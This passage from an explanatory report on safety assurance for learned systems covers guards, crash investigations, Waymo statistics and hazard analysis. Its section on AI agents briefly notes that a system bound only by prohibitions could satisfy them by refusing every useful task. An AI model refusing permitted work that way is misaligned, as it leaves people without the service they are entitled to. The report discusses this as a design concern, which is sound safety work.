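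The calculation treats both probabilities as known, but an assessor has to estimate them, and doubts about one channel can extend to the other. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the developers understood the safety requirements well. If they did, A fails with probability 0.0002 and B is imperfect with probability 0.002. If they did not, both probabilities are nine times as high. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the products is 1.64 × 10⁻⁵, which is higher than the 10⁻⁵ obtained by multiplying the averages.

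Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability C for faults common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. The limit becomes approximately

C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors use. The total in the example is then 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing the probability of B being imperfect by a factor of ten, to 10⁻³, lowers the total only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because the common faults now account for most of it.

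These figures cover only failures to act. A second channel that can stop the machine can also stop it needlessly, and the rates of needless stops can add up. A car's guard therefore needs a separate limit on false interventions. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

### Why two learned channels are different

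The same multiplication is not justified for two learned detectors. Neither detector is plausibly perfect, so the figure for each is a failure rate, and failures on the same demand can be linked because some situations are difficult for any detector. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the car may therefore miss more than one in a million.

Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect, perhaps because they are partly hidden at dusk. Each detector misses 10% of these and none of the others, so each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if the detectors err independently on any given hard case, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is

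0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴.

This is 100 times the product of the two failure rates, 10⁻⁶. In general, the probability that both channels fail is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures the extent to which the same cases are difficult for both. Assessors would need to know this covariance as well as the two rates. Littlewood and Rushby cite careful experiments on conventional programs in which separately developed versions did not fail independently.

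Machida (2025) describes the same problem for learned models. When two models must agree, their combined error rate is the first model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the second model repeats. For example, if two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the second repeats 30% of the first one's misses, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 3,300.

Machida also tested pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits, with the system giving an answer only when both agreed. The pairs used different combinations of two networks and two versions of each picture, one with added noise. The six combinations gave wrong answers in 0.33% to 0.84% of cases, while Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka's digit network was wrong in 1.19%. Two networks with that error rate would both be wrong in only about 0.014% of cases if their errors were independent, so even Machida's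 best pair was wrong far more often than independent errors would predict.

Redundancy can still be useful. In a driving simulator, Machida combined three object detectors by voting and damaged some of them by randomly changing their parameters. The combination tolerated one damaged detector but no longer assured safety when more were damaged. Regularly replacing the detectors with fresh copies prevented collisions on every tested route. Replacement repairs damage that occurs during operation, but a fresh copy still has every weakness from training.

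Littlewood and Rushby make a similar point about conventional systems. Airbus aircraft have flown for a very long time with diverse flight-control software, with no apparent critical failures in the systems that use it. This record is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much diversity reduces the failure rate of a new system. For the example car, a second detector is a good reason to expect fewer misses, but it doesn't justify a claim of one in a million.

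### When braking is the wrong response

Critics object that simple guards intervene crudely. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A backup guard that detects only an obstruction brakes hard at the last moment, which could cause a rear-end collision. False alarms would make this worse, and if the guard acted on the hypothetical monitor that raises one every 3.3 seconds, the car would be unusable.

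One remedy is to put a more capable learned guard in front of the backup. In the example, this guard could also treat the box as an unknown obstruction, but early enough for the car to change lanes. The backup would then rarely have to act. Another remedy is to give the car several backup guards, each for a narrow set of conditions that Bloomfield and Rushby call a micro-ODD. In dense traffic, the guard might use radar and emergency braking. On a fast road, it might use a camera and conventional image processing to detect obstacles further ahead, and slow the car gradually. The part that chooses between these guards also has to be reliable, although its task is probably simpler than recognising everything on the road.

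Braking also cannot prevent every kind of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which automatic emergency braking gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side-on collisions at junctions. Driverless taxis in San Francisco have obstructed emergency services without hitting anything, and a guard that stops the car could make such an obstruction worse.

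Defenders of simple guards reply that accidents have many causes but only a few possible last-second responses, essentially braking or swerving, so a guard doesn't need to identify the cause. This is reasonable for a stationary queue ahead, where the 90-metre calculation applies whether the detector, the controller or the driver is at fault. It doesn't address the objection about side collisions or blocked ambulances. The guard can support the claim that the car avoids most frontal collisions, but other safety claims need other evidence.

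The objection about faulty perception is the hardest to answer. Engineers can give the guard separate sensors and an easier task than the main detector's. It could draw a generous box around anything solid, without having to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian or estimate where someone is looking. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that such a system would be more trustworthy, but they consider this difficult to demonstrate. The two systems will also sometimes disagree, which can cause more false alarms.

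Bloomfield and Rushby also propose that the perception system use the car's current picture of the road to predict what the sensors should detect next, and investigate large errors. For example, if a vehicle that the car has been following suddenly disappears, the system could infer that something undetected is blocking the view, such as a white lorry against clouds, and slow down. The prediction errors would provide continuous feedback on the picture's accuracy. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this method to justify only modest confidence, enough to argue that the conventional backup will rarely have to act.

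### Cheaper proofs for the simple part

A guard's simplicity has been important partly because proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years. AI is now reducing the time needed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

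Nobody has to trust the model that writes such a proof, because a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). If a proof is rejected, the model tries again. Kleppmann expects cheaper proofs to lead people to verify much more software. The car's engineers could then verify a somewhat more capable guard, such as one that adjusts its threshold to wet roads and moving traffic.

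The properties proved for the libraries are narrower than a guard would need. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover specified ways of calling the code, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system. They show that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A guard with the wrong braking distance could have all of these properties, so engineers would still have to specify when it must brake and show that its assumptions about the road, brakes and sensors are right.

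### Rules for the actions of AI agents

Developers also use guards for AI agents that act through software. A customer-service agent, for example, might have to send each refund through a conventional program that refuses any amount above the ticket price. The rule applies however the language model arrived at the amount. An instruction in the model's prompt gives much weaker protection, because the model might not follow it.

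*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes a system from the company MSBAI that applies this pattern to engineering work. Learned models propose actions, and a rules engine checks every consequential action against fixed limits before it takes effect. The rules use explicit quantities and units. A tested simulation or other conventional algorithm then confirms the result. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a second language model would be a less independent reviewer, because it may share the first model's training and blind spots.

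In 100 simulations of airflow around unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the full workflow raised the share that reached a stable result from under 1% to 74%. Without the rules layer, a measure of how well the simulations captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface fell by 13 percentage points. These results show that rules can improve an agent's work, but they don't measure how much harm the rules prevent.

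Gopinath (2026) points out in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that if rules only forbid actions, a system can satisfy them by refusing every useful task. The paper therefore recommends also specifying what the system must remain able to do. For the refund agent, developers could require that valid requests still succeed.

A rules engine is easiest to build when the facts it needs, such as the price of a ticket, are in a reliable database. It is much harder to build when a rule depends on what a customer meant or whether a document is genuine. If a language model makes that judgement, the guard has the same weakness as a car's guard that relies on the learned detector.

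## What accident reports and operating records show

A learned system's failures in service provide further evidence. An accident investigation reconstructs one failure in detail, while a fleet's operating record covers many failures in much less detail.

### A pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

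| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
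| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving sideways. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

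The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds it was 74 metres away and travelling at 72 kilometres an hour. Braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 29 metres, plus the distance covered before the brakes took effect.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, and in such cases the design called only for an alert and a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 kilometres an hour. If it had braked as hard as the road surface allowed as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 43 kilometres an hour, even with half a second lost before the brakes responded.

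Two backups also failed to prevent the crash. The human operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but the car switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The braking system avoided the crash in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 16 kilometres an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

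Several kinds of check could have caught the fault. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, so comparing the specification with ordinary driving should have revealed the omission. A metamorphic test could have replayed a recording, changed only an object's label, and checked that the object's predicted movement stayed roughly the same. During the drive, a monitor could have raised an alarm when the label kept changing, and a working guard could have braked the vehicle.

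Much of the fault was in the rules around the learned components, so a better detector might have hidden the problem for longer without fixing it. In the company's simulation, Uber's September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions, began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That result shows that the new version handles this crash, but not how often others would occur. Uber's cars had already driven the same route about 50,000 times. Even if all those trips had used the same software, the 3/p rule would have supported only a claim of at most one fatal crash in about 17,000 trips.

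### A fallback that caused harm

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines* that the taxi then dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise stopped its driverless operations that month. In its recall notice, the company said the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so the taxi pulled over instead of staying where it was.

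Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash, but here it was dangerous. Before use, engineers could have simulated what happens after each type of collision, including one that leaves a person under the car. A run-time rule could have required the car to stay still after any contact with a person, or whenever a person close to the car disappeared from its sensors too quickly to have walked away. This rule would sometimes leave cars blocking traffic, so developers would have to weigh the risk of another crash against the risk of injuring someone by moving the car.

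The case shows that a fallback needs its own hazard analysis, but not whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published the mileage they needed.

### School buses in Austin

US drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. The road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a driverless Waymo taxi failed to do so in Georgia. Schools in Austin, Texas, reported more cases, including one in which a student was still in the road. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the schools counted five incidents in November, although Waymo had said it had already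 deployed updates.

Waymo finished updating its cars by 17 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It declined a request to suspend service in school districts (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi passed another Austin school bus that had its lights flashing and both stop arms out (Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026)). The NTSB's investigation, which also covers an incident two days later, was still open in September 2026.

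Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, concludes that Waymo's recall did not fully solve its cars' problem with school buses, and he expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers (*Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, Claims Journal, 2026).

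The rule is unusually easy to specify. Once the car has stopped for a bus with its signals on, it must stay stopped until they are turned off. Simulations with buses at many angles and distances could test this before use, and engineers could repeat them after every update. A run-time monitor for the rule works only if the car recognises the signals. A more cautious monitor could treat every stationary school bus as if it were loading children, but the car would sometimes wait needlessly.

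The failure rate can't be calculated from the reports because they don't include how often the cars stopped correctly for buses. Nineteen passings in 1,900 encounters would be a rate of 1%, while 19 in 190,000 would be 0.01%. To show that an update had reduced the rate to at most one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 representative encounters without a failure. Its comparison of the cars with human drivers would also require the human failure rate.

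### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes enough mileage data for readers to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas through June 2026. Its human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and total mileage on similar roads in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most, and it counts its own crashes whoever was at fault.

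The table gives results for several outcomes, using counts derived from the company's published figures. The intervals use the standard method for counts of rare events and treat the human rate as exact, so they leave out any error in that benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
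| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They found that 22% met or possibly met that standard, and 64 of those crashes involved driverless Waymo cars. In the next table, a relative rate below 1 means that Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

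| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Relative rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Car hits the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

The overall reduction of 68% is clear, but the intervals for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are compatible with Waymo being better or worse than human drivers. Waymo's longer record now gives much narrower intervals for injuries to these groups.

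Fatal crashes are still too rare to estimate Waymo's rate reliably. Teoh and colleagues found none in the period they studied, but human drivers would have had about 1.1 over the same distance, and none about a third of the time. At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with half that rate would have about three, but human drivers would also have three or fewer by chance about 15% of the time. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

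### Disputes about the human benchmark

The comparison is open to question because driverless-taxi companies report even trivial contacts, while people leave many crashes unreported. Waymo therefore raises its human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries.

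Another objection is that a driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one person. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was injured in 28% of the more severe crashes of driverless cars from several companies, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. The share was 44% among occupied driverless cars, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The similar reduction in airbag crashes supports this reply. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to injury may be a real benefit, although extra taxi traffic could cancel it.

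The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that the comparison measures its cars' effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are fair, because the comparison can show whether the cars make roads safer but not whether they drive as safely as a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues stress that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a car safe.

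Local conditions are harder to match. Waymo's adjustment accounts for where its cars drive but not the time of day. Neither side of the comparison includes freeways or much snow, so the results can't support claims about either. Teoh and colleagues also warn against applying the results to other companies or new cities.

In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang studied, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only about 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind. Among human drivers the two are equally common. Frequent sudden braking, which some critics suspect of cautious software, would lower this ratio by causing more crashes from behind, but Jang found no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact. Teoh and colleagues' estimate also points towards fewer crashes from behind, though its interval just includes no difference.

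The choice of outcome can also mislead. Counting tows as a sign of severity would make automated cars look worse, because companies tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even if the damage is slight. Jang's full set of crashes, which includes automated cars with a human supervisor on board, contains 791 in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

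### Warnings before anyone is hurt

Crash rates reveal problems late and omit failures that happen to hurt nobody. None of the school-bus incidents in Austin involved a collision, so they would not appear in injury statistics. Engineers can detect such failures earlier with safety performance indicators, which attach a measurable threshold to a claim in the assurance case.

For the example car, the main claim might be that it very rarely injures pedestrians. A supporting claim could be that it comes within one metre of a pedestrian on at most one in 100,000 passes. The indicator is the share of passes that are actually that close. If the fleet records five violations in 100,000 passes, the supporting claim is almost certainly wrong, because a car that met it would have five or more only about 0.4% of the time. Nobody has been hurt, but the argument for the car's safety can no longer rely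 on that claim, and engineers have to find out why it failed.

An indicator can concern any part of the argument. For example, Uber could have counted how often its software discarded a moving object's past positions. The company's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, so they gave little warning of this fault.

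The measurement must not depend entirely on the component that the claim is about. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car records no violation, however close it passes. Engineers can compensate by checking a sample of recordings with other sensors or by collecting outside reports, as when Austin's schools reported the passings. Good results also don't prove the main claim, because a car that always keeps its distance from the people it detects may still hit someone it misses.

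Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using early warnings and near-miss detection even for systems whose failures society could not accept, so that people can intervene before development or deployment reaches a critical stage.

### Letting each period support the next

A company has no long operating record when it starts operating, so it can use bootstrapping, which means starting on a small scale and using each failure-free period as evidence for a longer one. If engineers are 95% confident before use that the system has no dangerous faults, they can apply the worst-case calculation (an example of conservative Bayesian inference) that earlier justified a ten-fold extension to smaller steps as well.

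| Length of the next period | Lowest chance of getting through it without a failure |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of all experience so far | 99.8% |
| As long as all experience so far | 98.7% |
| Ten times all experience so far | 96.4% |

Expanding the fleet in smaller steps gives engineers more opportunities to stop and keeps the fleet smaller when a fault first appears, but it doesn't make the car safer per mile.

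Koopman has long objected to developing self-driving cars through a cycle of driving, failing and fixing. There may be so many kinds of rare, dangerous surprise that each fix removes only one, while further driving keeps revealing others. A clean record puts an upper bound on their combined rate, but after a million miles that bound is still as high as about three per million miles, so a much larger fleet could meet its first serious surprise within days. Each expansion also puts other road users at risk, usually without their consent.

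Bloomfield and Rushby answer part of this objection because they don't rely on mileage alone. They want strong confidence before the first trip, mainly from conventional guards, and then use experience to extend it. They accept some learning by doing for new technologies when some failures are tolerable, but not as the main safeguard when a failure would be irreversible or catastrophic for society. Their answer is convincing only if the initial confidence is justified. Nobody has shown how to justify 95% confidence for a car whose guard depends on a learned detector, and without it the percentages in the table no longer hold.

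### After the model changes

Bootstrapping also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers of learned systems update them often. Retraining can change a network's output for any input, including inputs that the old version handled correctly. For example, an update meant to improve behaviour around school buses could make the detector worse at recognising cyclists.

The old driving record still counts as evidence for the new version to the extent that engineers are confident the new version is no worse. As the earlier mileage calculation showed, if they have even modest doubt, they may need to drive the new version more miles than the old record contains.

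One way to gain this confidence is to run both versions on the same recordings. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of harmful differences.

Suppose the old detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000. Engineers replay 300,000 independent, representative encounters and find no pedestrian whom the old version detected and the new one missed. By the 3/p rule, they can be 95% confident that such new misses occur at most once in 100,000 encounters, and therefore that the new detector misses at most about two pedestrians in 100,000. The comparison needs few human labels because people examine only the cases where the versions disagree.

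Replaying old recordings can't fully test a system whose actions affect its later inputs. If a new version of a car's software brakes earlier, the car would reach a different position and its camera would record pictures that the old recording doesn't contain. Engineers then need simulations or supervised driving. The operating record of an unchanged part, such as a conventional guard, still applies as long as the part's inputs and tasks also stay the same.

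Waymo's crash statistics combine all its software versions. The company argues that splitting the miles by version would make the results less certain, that recent versions account for most of the distance, and that researchers often group different manufacturers' systems when studying technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo assesses each new version separately before release. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect so far but is a weak check on the latest version.

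Suppose Waymo's latest version has driven 10 million miles and is as dangerous as the average human driver. It would cause about two serious-injury crashes, raising Waymo's total from 3 to 5, and the combined record would still show a 91% reduction. Injury crashes of any severity would reveal the problem much sooner, because the new version would cause about 38 in those 10 million miles instead of the usual 7. Even a version that only doubled the usual rate would cause about 13, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

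Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so developers can check within weeks whether a new software version changes the rate of frequent events such as minor crashes and near misses. To draw conclusions about deaths, they have to assume that an update that leaves those rates unchanged has not made the rarest crashes more common. Regulators in some fields let developers agree in advance which changes they may make and what tests must follow, but the tests still have to support that assumption. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey warns that current US data collection isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies don't have to report their mileage, so outsiders often cannot calculate a crash rate for a whole fleet, let alone for one version of its software.

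## Choosing what to verify, and when

A company has to decide what to verify long before it has an operating record, and it cannot afford every kind of proof, test and monitor for every part. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual order of work for conventional critical systems. Engineers find the hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, then write requirements that remove or reduce them, turn these into specifications for the parts, and collect evidence. With learned components, the decisions come in roughly this order:

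1. Identify the hazards. For the example car, one hazard is that it keeps driving towards a person in the road.
2. State a requirement for the whole system: the car must stop before it reaches the person.
3. Divide the requirement among the parts. The detector has to report the person in time, the controller has to command braking, and the brakes have to slow the car at the assumed rate.
4. Fix the operational design domain, here main roads outside towns, without snow, at up to 100 kilometres an hour.
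5. Set a tolerable failure rate for each requirement.
6. Match each claim with evidence strong enough to support it.

Engineers usually go through these steps several times, because a remedy can create a new hazard. For example, if the car brakes for every doubtful object, drivers behind may run into it.

### Finding the hazards

Chemical engineers developed a method called HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) in the 1970s. A team of experts takes each part of a system, or each flow of data between parts, and combines it with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "late". For each combination, they consider what could cause the deviation and what harm it could do. Applied to the gap that the detector sends to the controller, the method might give these results:

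| Guideword | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | No gap arrives | The controller keeps using the last one and drives on |
| More | The reported gap is too large | The car brakes too late |
| Less | The reported gap is too small | The car brakes hard for no reason, and another car hits it from behind |
| Late | The gap is half a second old | At 100 kilometres an hour, a stationary obstacle is 14 metres closer than reported |

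*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adds five guidewords for learned components: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label some of the data). It applies guidewords to the development of a system as well as its operation. In its example, an underwater vehicle uses a camera to find its dock. If no camera data arrives, the vehicle may follow an erratic path, so the paper proposes a second guidance system that uses sound. For development, it combines "wrong" with "label" to identify mistakes by the people who label pictures, and proposes a check on those labels.

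For AI systems that produce language, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest phrases such as "is a lie" or "is biased". The car's team would probably also need a word such as "unstable", because none of the five new guidewords directly covers an output that keeps changing. Uber's test car discarded an object's past positions whenever the object's label changed, and the team could have found this fault by considering what happens when a label is unstable.

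Another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control. It covers design errors, human decisions and organisational problems as well as broken parts, as *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) explains. Analysts draw a diagram of what controls what and which feedback each controller receives, then look for four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the command to brake, these are:

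- The car does not brake although a person is ahead.
- The car brakes although the road is clear and a lorry is close behind.
- The car brakes after the last moment at which it could have stopped in time.
- The car releases the brakes before it has slowed down enough.

The analysts then work out why each of these could happen and write requirements to prevent it.

Most analysts apply STPA only to a system in operation. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers and found only two that also modelled the development process. Their own version, DeepSTPA, treats developers' decisions as control actions. They applied it to an emergency-braking system that learned from rewards, and listed writing an incomplete reward function among the unsafe actions. For example, a developer who penalised collisions but not needless hard braking could produce a car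 that brakes constantly.

Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but slower and more difficult. This is weak evidence because it is their own judgement of one example. Still, many failures of learned components start in development. For example, an analyst who examined how the car's training pictures were chosen might notice that few of them show people carrying umbrellas at dusk.

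A learned controller is hard to analyse on paper because nobody can read the reasons for its commands. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses experiments to look for unsafe actions. Its example is a delivery drone that must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The method divides the drone's mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and tests the trained controller on each part separately. It then adds disturbances in steps, such as wind of up to 40 miles an hour, sensor data up to five frames late, or an obstruction covering up to half of the field of view.

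The results can improve the training and set limits for a run-time monitor. If the drone kept its distance in winds of up to 25 miles an hour but not in stronger ones, the monitor could stop it from flying when the wind exceeds that speed. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee, since the drone could still fail under a combination of conditions that nobody tried.

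No method finds every hazard, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that analysts often draw the system's boundary too narrowly. They cite a study that applied STPA to a learned system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases, the analysis found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and institutions used the system.

### From a hazard to a requirement on the detector

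A requirement for the whole car does not directly specify how good the detector has to be, so engineers have to work that out. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that published safety arguments often skip this step. One argument included a claim about crashes per million miles and a claim that a detector found traffic lights in 87% of the images that contained them, but did not connect the two figures.

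Salay and colleagues connect perception errors to crashes by looking for hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in that situation. For example, a car waiting to turn across traffic might fail to detect an oncoming vehicle for several frames and pull out. Failing to detect a distant vehicle may be harmless, so a detector's overall accuracy is a poor measure of its safety.

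Suppose the example car's detector can first recognise a person at 100 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, with a half-second brake delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 78 metres to stop. It covers the other 22 metres in about 0.8 seconds, or 23 frames. The detector can therefore miss the person in most of those frames without causing a crash, but a miss that lasts until the person is less than 78 metres away is hazardous.

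Engineers can now turn a tolerable crash rate into a limit on such misses. Suppose the makers allow the car one serious crash in 10 million hours, and reserve a tenth of this for missed pedestrians, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Suppose also that once in 100 hours the car meets a person whom it would hit if it did not brake. If every long miss ends in a crash and the driver never intervenes, then

10⁻² encounters per hour × misses per encounter ≤ 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour,

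so the detector may miss at most one such person in a million. By the 3/p rule, supporting that claim takes 3 million independent encounters without a long miss. This is hardly feasible, so the makers have to add other protection, accept a higher crash rate or change the conditions in which the car operates.

### Narrowing the operating conditions

Suppose the makers limit the cruise control to motorways, and this cuts the rate of dangerous encounters to one in 10,000 hours. The detector is then allowed to miss one person in 10,000, and engineers need 30,000 encounters to support that miss rate. Collecting them through ordinary driving would take 300 million hours, so engineers would have to stage or simulate them. They would also need at least 30,000 hours of recorded motorway driving to support the assumed encounter rate. The restriction also means that owners lose the cruise control on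 all other main roads, and that the car has to hand control back to the driver at every exit.

A lower speed limit also makes the task easier. At 60 kilometres an hour the car can stop in about 31 metres instead of 78, and a person looks two and a half times as tall in the camera picture at 31 metres as at 78. However, a 50-kilometre drive takes 50 minutes instead of 30.

Excluding difficult weather can greatly reduce the failure rate, but only if the car recognises that weather. For example, the earlier detector errs on about 1.1% of images if a fifth of them come from rainy nights. Switching the system off on rainy nights lowers the rate to 0.1% but also removes a fifth of the service. If the check on conditions misses one rainy-night image in ten, the error rate among the accepted images is 0.22%, more than twice the 0.1% achieved when it catches them all.

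The National Academies make the same point about any domain check that relies on machine learning, because errors in the check can make the whole system unsafe. They also recommend dividing the domain into scenarios, such as merging onto a fast road or turning across a pedestrian crossing, and setting an accuracy target for each. Separate targets keep good results in common scenarios from hiding bad results in rare ones.

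The operating conditions defined for a whole system can differ from those defined for its learned component. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) define the system's conditions, list its functions, decide which function the learned component performs, and then derive that component's conditions in finer detail. They follow guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which uses the term "operational design domain" only for the learned component's conditions.

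For the car, the controller's domain would be a set of combinations of speed, gap and closing speed. Weather would not be included, because the controller receives no information about it. The detector's domain would include brightness, raindrops on the lens and how much of a person is hidden. If the makers later raised the speed limit to 120 kilometres an hour, a record of how each component's conditions follow from those of the whole system would help engineers find what to check again.

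Bloomfield and Rushby's micro-ODDs narrow the conditions further, and each is matched to one backup guard. Their boundaries need not follow road types or other familiar categories. For example, a car in a traffic jam, moving at up to 40 kilometres an hour, can stop in about 16 metres. Engineers then need to verify only that the radar detects any solid obstacle within that distance and that the car brakes in time, which they can test on a track.

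Using several micro-ODDs can restore some of the lost service, but it adds work. The car has to slow down or hand over control when none applies. It also has to stay safe during every change from one micro-ODD to another, and with four micro-ODDs there are up to 12 such changes.

Narrowing the task can help in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby note that analysts can predict the hazards of an AI system with one specific function much better than those of a general-purpose language model, which people may use for almost anything. A medical-advice system, for example, does not need to answer questions about chemical weapons, so its developers can block those questions.

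### How much to trust the learned component

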